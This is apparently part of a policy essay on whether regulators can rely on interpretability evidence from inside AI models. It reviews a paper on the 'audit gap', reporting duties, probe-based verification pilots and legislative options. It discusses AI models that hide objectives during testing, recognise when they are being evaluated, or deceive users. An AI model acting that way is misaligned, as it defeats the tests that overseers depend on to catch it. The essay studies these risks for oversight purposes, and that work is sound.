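The proposals also differ in who must prove their case when the evidence is uncertain. A licensing system such as MONITOR's keeps a model unreleased until the developer satisfies the regulator, so an unexplained finding can delay release. Under an emergency power, the model stays in use until the government shows that it is dangerous, so the same uncertainty makes a suspension harder to justify. A single flag from an imperfect test could therefore justify withholding approval for a few weeks for a second test, but not suspending a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

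### When should a finding be reportable?

A law could require developers to report what they find inside their models without waiting for an incident, but a badly drafted law would send the regulator too many false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors 200 worrying features in each model version, and each feature has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. The developer would expect two false alarms per version, or 100 a year if it tests 50 versions a year.

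Regulators could require developers to report any finding that leads them to change their training, safeguards or release plans. A company that has acted on a finding can't easily claim it was too uncertain to report. But some companies might then avoid acting on findings so they don't have to report them. It would be safer to add a second trigger that doesn't depend on the company's response, such as when a causal experiment supports a finding and a separate team replicates the result.

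A reporting duty, like liability based on knowledge, gives companies a reason not to examine their models, so the law would have to require some examination too. It could also keep a prompt report from counting as an admission of fault.

Employees matter more here than in most reporting systems, because outsiders can't see an internal finding until the company discloses it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the July version of FRONTIER, points out that the bill let any member of the public report an incident but did not protect whistleblowers. An interpretability researcher whose managers had dismissed the deception finding could have reported it to the government, but the company could have fired them for doing so.

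### The audit gap

The best-developed argument that regulators are asking for the wrong evidence comes from Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that behavioural tests work well for many purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a certain ability. They object to using these tests to support claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during tests can produce exactly the same results as a model with no hidden objective, so no number of passed tests can rule one out.

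Bayes' rule shows how far this argument goes. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective. Let d be the chance that the test flags such a model and f the chance that it flags a sound one. If the model passes, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A model that hides perfectly is flagged no more often than a sound one, so d = f and the formula gives p again, which means that passing the test hasn't changed the estimate. If the model hides imperfectly, the test will sometimes catch it, so d is larger than f and a pass is mildly reassuring. The argument is therefore strongest for models that are very good at recognising tests. Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 suggests that such models are no longer a remote possibility, although recognising a test is different from hiding an objective during it.

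Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Their term "audit gap" describes the mismatch between the access that a rule presupposes and the access that independent checkers have. For each rule i, they write Aᵢ for the access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes and Vᵢ for the highest access that outside evaluators routinely get. Both are levels on a five-step scale:

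behavioural < documents < grey-box < white-box < state-embedded.

At the last step, government bodies check the model using their own legal authority, as in China. The gap is the interval from Vᵢ to Aᵢ. A rule is green if Vᵢ ≥ Aᵢ, amber if controlled access could close the gap, and red if evaluators don't yet have the necessary access at scale.

They applied this to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Three are red: the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Sixteen are amber, including Article 55. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questionnaires, is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

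### How well does the coding hold up?

The colours don't follow from the definition. Eight of the amber rules require only "behavioural" access, the lowest level on the scale, which outside evaluators routinely have. Vᵢ is therefore at least as high as Aᵢ for these rules, and all eight should be green. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access code, behavioural plus documents, but one is amber and the other red.

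Seth and Sankarapu seem to have coded two different things. The access level records what evidence a rule accepts, while the colour shows whether that evidence could support the claims they think the rule depends on. It would be clearer to define the audit gap as the difference between the access needed to check a rule's safety claims and the access independent checkers have. That definition fits their argument better, but it makes the result depend heavily on which claims they read into each law.

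SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu infer that developers must be able to show that warning signs of a loss of control are absent, and a few lines later they describe the absence of hidden objectives as something "the statute requires". But the law doesn't require developers to state that hidden objectives are absent. A developer could comply by reporting that it had looked for them and couldn't rule them out.

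They also wrongly write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of SB 1047. The enacted law has penalties, enforced by the state's attorney general, as TechBriefly's summary confirms. Their text counts four red rules, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice. They checked only four of the 21 rules against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They did test whether the overall result survives if five disputed rules change colour, and they published their reasoning for each rule so that others can redo the coding. But the test still relies on their reading of the laws, which is the main source of doubt.

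Both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company that does interpretability research, so their employer could benefit if regulators wanted more of it. But the paper's proposals are more modest than its title might suggest, since it recommends voluntary trials and opposes an early legal requirement. The argument about claims of absence also doesn't depend on the coding. The 21 colours are better read as showing where that argument might apply than as measuring how large the gap is.

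### The proposed pilot

Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers who already let outsiders test models before release should add three kinds of internal evidence. Their example is a claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer would supply:

- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help
- an activation-patching experiment that identifies which parts of the model cause the refusals
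- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training and wasn't there before

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. A verifier would then rerun the developer's code inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed. The rerun would have a fixed amount of computing time, such as one day on a single high-end AI chip. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the results did not reproduce.

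Setting the thresholds beforehand and publishing failures would improve on current practice, but the design has several weaknesses. The verifier reruns the developer's own code, so the rerun would repeat any mistake in it. The comparison before and after safety training requires only a difference above zero, which random variation would produce about half the time even if training had no effect. A sound mechanism could also fail the comparison, because a model may learn to recognise dangerous requests from ordinary text before safety training begins.

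The pilot's largest weakness is that it doesn't test the kind of claim that motivated it. The paper requires that the verifier be able to check each claim on a set of held-out examples. This is possible for a claim that a model refuses to help with weapons, but not for a claim that it has no hidden objectives, because nobody can assemble examples of an objective that nobody has identified. A successful pilot would usefully show that outsiders can reproduce interpretability results under controlled conditions, but the hardest part of the audit gap would remain.

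Model size also limits what regulators can demand. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call full patching on models above 405 billion parameters "aspirational", because secure environments can't yet run such models at a reasonable cost. The models that worry regulators most are probably above that size.

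### Should internal evidence be mandatory?

The case for a mandate starts with the weakness of voluntary arrangements. In a September 2026 letter to US senators, a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and that audits must be independent and compulsory (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The groups didn't ask for interpretability in particular, but their argument applies especially to internal evidence, because a developer can refuse access to activations much more easily than it can stop people from testing a public model's outputs.

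Internal evidence can also reveal things that outputs don't. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study of reasoning models in which a probe detected that a model's intention to refuse a harmful request collapsed partway through its reasoning. The final answer alone would have shown that the model complied, but not that its safety training had worked until then. They also cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They think the methods exist but outside verifiers lack the access to run them. A mandate would supply that access, and methods tend to improve when people have to use them.

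The limits of those same probes are an argument against requiring internal evidence. Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and a hidden objective that arises by accident would almost by definition be unfamiliar. Seth and Sankarapu also cite AuditBench as a sign that internal audits are becoming practical, but its automated auditor did best with a tool that didn't use the model's internals.

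Internal evidence cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective either. The formula for a passed test also applies to a probe. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a hidden objective, and the probe wrongly flags 1% of models without one. A pass lowers the chance to 0.1% if the probe catches 90% of models with hidden objectives, but only to 0.8% if it catches 20%. Nobody knows which detection rate is more realistic, because researchers have measured these probes mainly on faults they created themselves.

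A mandate could also lock a weak method into law. A legislator who consulted experts in early 2024 might reasonably have required companies to report results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Within about a year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was disappointed by its own SAE results. Under such a law, companies would have had to keep producing SAE reports while researchers moved to other methods.

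A mandate could also reward paperwork. Yoo's experiment showed that irrelevant SAE labels can easily make a report look well supported. A developer could go further and train a model to represent a property in a way that a required probe easily detects, even if that representation has little to do with how the model behaves. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their pilot is that it might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. They respond by requiring three kinds of evidence, which helps only to the extent that the three don't fail together.

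Some people would rather improve behavioural tests and combine them with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The aviation and medical device industries rely on something similar. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet, while AI has no such limits yet. Their reply is fair, but it also counts against requiring evidence from inside models, because researchers who can't list the ways a model might fail can't specify which internal tests would cover them.

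*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research agenda by Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 others, supports a middle position. It treats turning technical progress into policy tools as one of the field's unsolved problems. Seth and Sankarapu read it as saying that scale and calibration are difficult but potentially tractable. Lan and colleagues cite its warning that, without extensive hypothesis testing, researchers leave much room for subjective interpretation and cannot choose objectively between competing explanations. Researchers can tolerate this because their disputes can stay open for years, but a regulator usually has to decide within weeks.

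On this evidence, regulators should be able to demand evidence from inside a model when the developer already has it, and to run their own tests where a specific concern justifies it. The evidence doesn't yet support requiring every model to pass a particular interpretability test before release.

### What a regulator needs from a finding

To restrict a model, a regulator needs a test that its own staff can repeat, a threshold set before anyone saw the result, people who can challenge the developer's explanation, and a record that will stand up in court. Researchers usually supply only a paper, some code and an argument that the result is interesting.

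Under the July version of FRONTIER, a provisional emergency order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would have required a new finding. The developer could have requested an expedited hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have had to justify the order, and then gone to federal court. So the government might have had about six weeks to turn a preliminary suspicion into evidence that could survive questioning by the developer's experts.

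Those experts would have plenty to ask. Lan and colleagues list common errors in interpretability experiments, and each suggests a line of cross-examination:

| Possible error | What the developer's expert would ask |
|---|---|
| Missing sanity check | Does the method find the same "deception feature" in a model with random weights? |
| Selective examples | How many transcripts did you examine, and how did you choose these? |
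| No causal test | Does the model's behaviour change when you remove the feature? |
| Incomplete feature | How often does the model deceive people while the feature is inactive? |
| Sensitivity to the setup | Does the result hold with other prompts and another way of measuring the effect? |

The researchers in the invented example could answer the third question, because the model reported more of its own mistakes when they suppressed the features. They would still need a control with random features, and if they couldn't answer the other questions, the finding might be rejected at a hearing.

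The results of even a careful experiment may fit more than one explanation. Lan and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that several different circuits (sets of connected parts within a model) can account equally well for the same behaviour. A developer could therefore offer a harmless explanation that fits all the regulator's data. The regulator's best response is to claim only that the model conceals mistakes under realistic conditions and that the internal evidence makes an innocent explanation less likely. If it can show both, it doesn't have to prove how the model deceives people.

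Regulators, like developers, should commit to a threshold before they see the results. If a developer's probe scores 0.94 and the regulator then sets the threshold at 0.95, the developer will say that the regulator changed the standard, and a judge may agree.

Staff may be the hardest requirement to meet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, as sidelined and short of resources and talent. The July version of FRONTIER didn't mention CAISI and gave nearly all of the act's tasks to a new official, without a section setting up that official's office. An earlier bipartisan draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and allowed the government to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The SAFE AI Act would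 give CAISI much larger responsibilities, including limiting how quickly developers may increase their models' capabilities. CAISI could not carry out these responsibilities if it had to rely on developers' staff to explain the results.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet, and a private market could attract the money and talent to build them. Private firms can hire faster than a government department, but a regulator that relies on them still needs a few specialists of its own to tell a good verifier from a lenient one. It should be able to repeat the central experiment from, for example, one report in twenty.

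### Method, outcome, disclosure or research?

A legislature that wants regulators to make use of internal evidence has four main options. The examples in the table are invented.

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a method | Every developer must run a deception probe | Inspectors can easily check that it happened | The method may become outdated or turn into a formality |
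| Require an outcome | Serious misbehaviour must stay below a set rate | Developers can use whatever works | Some outcomes, such as having no hidden objectives, can't be verified |
| Require disclosure | Developers must report which internal tests they ran and what they found | Works with immature methods and lets others check | Developers who look less have less to disclose |
| Fund research | Public money for tests, models with planted faults and trained staff | Could create the tests that the other approaches need | Protects nobody in the meantime |

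Outcome rules work best where ordinary tests can measure the result. A financial regulator can tell lenders that their use of postcodes must not lead to ethnic discrimination and let them choose the method, because anyone with data on enough loan applications can check the outcome. This approach fails for hidden objectives in a model. If a rule bans them, the developer can declare that it found none, and the regulator has no way to dispute that.

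For the largest models, disclosure is the most useful first step, provided that the law also requires developers to examine their models. A developer could choose its own methods but would have to report each one, its error rates, the controls it ran, any result it couldn't explain and whether the finding changed a decision. It could answer "We ran no internal tests", but would have to publish that answer under a named executive's signature. Biology has a precedent in MIAME, a standard that Lan and colleagues point to. It sets out the minimum information researchers must report about a certain kind of genetic experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it, but leaves them free to choose what to study.

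Developers should give the regulator their full disclosure and give the public a version with trade secrets removed. The regulator can then compare developers, which no outsider can do now. If three companies report similar deception features and a fourth reports none, the fourth may have a better model or may have searched less well, and the regulator would know to inspect it.

Research funding should go first to the work regulators need before they can trust a test, namely building collections of models with known faults and running repeated trials. The collections should be built by people who don't sell the tests, and the trials run by teams who don't know which models are faulty. A method could become compulsory once two independent teams had measured similar error rates on faults that neither had created, and the rule requiring it should expire after perhaps two years unless the method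 passes again. Seth and Sankarapu set a comparable condition on their own position, which they say they would substantially revise if trials over two or three years showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.
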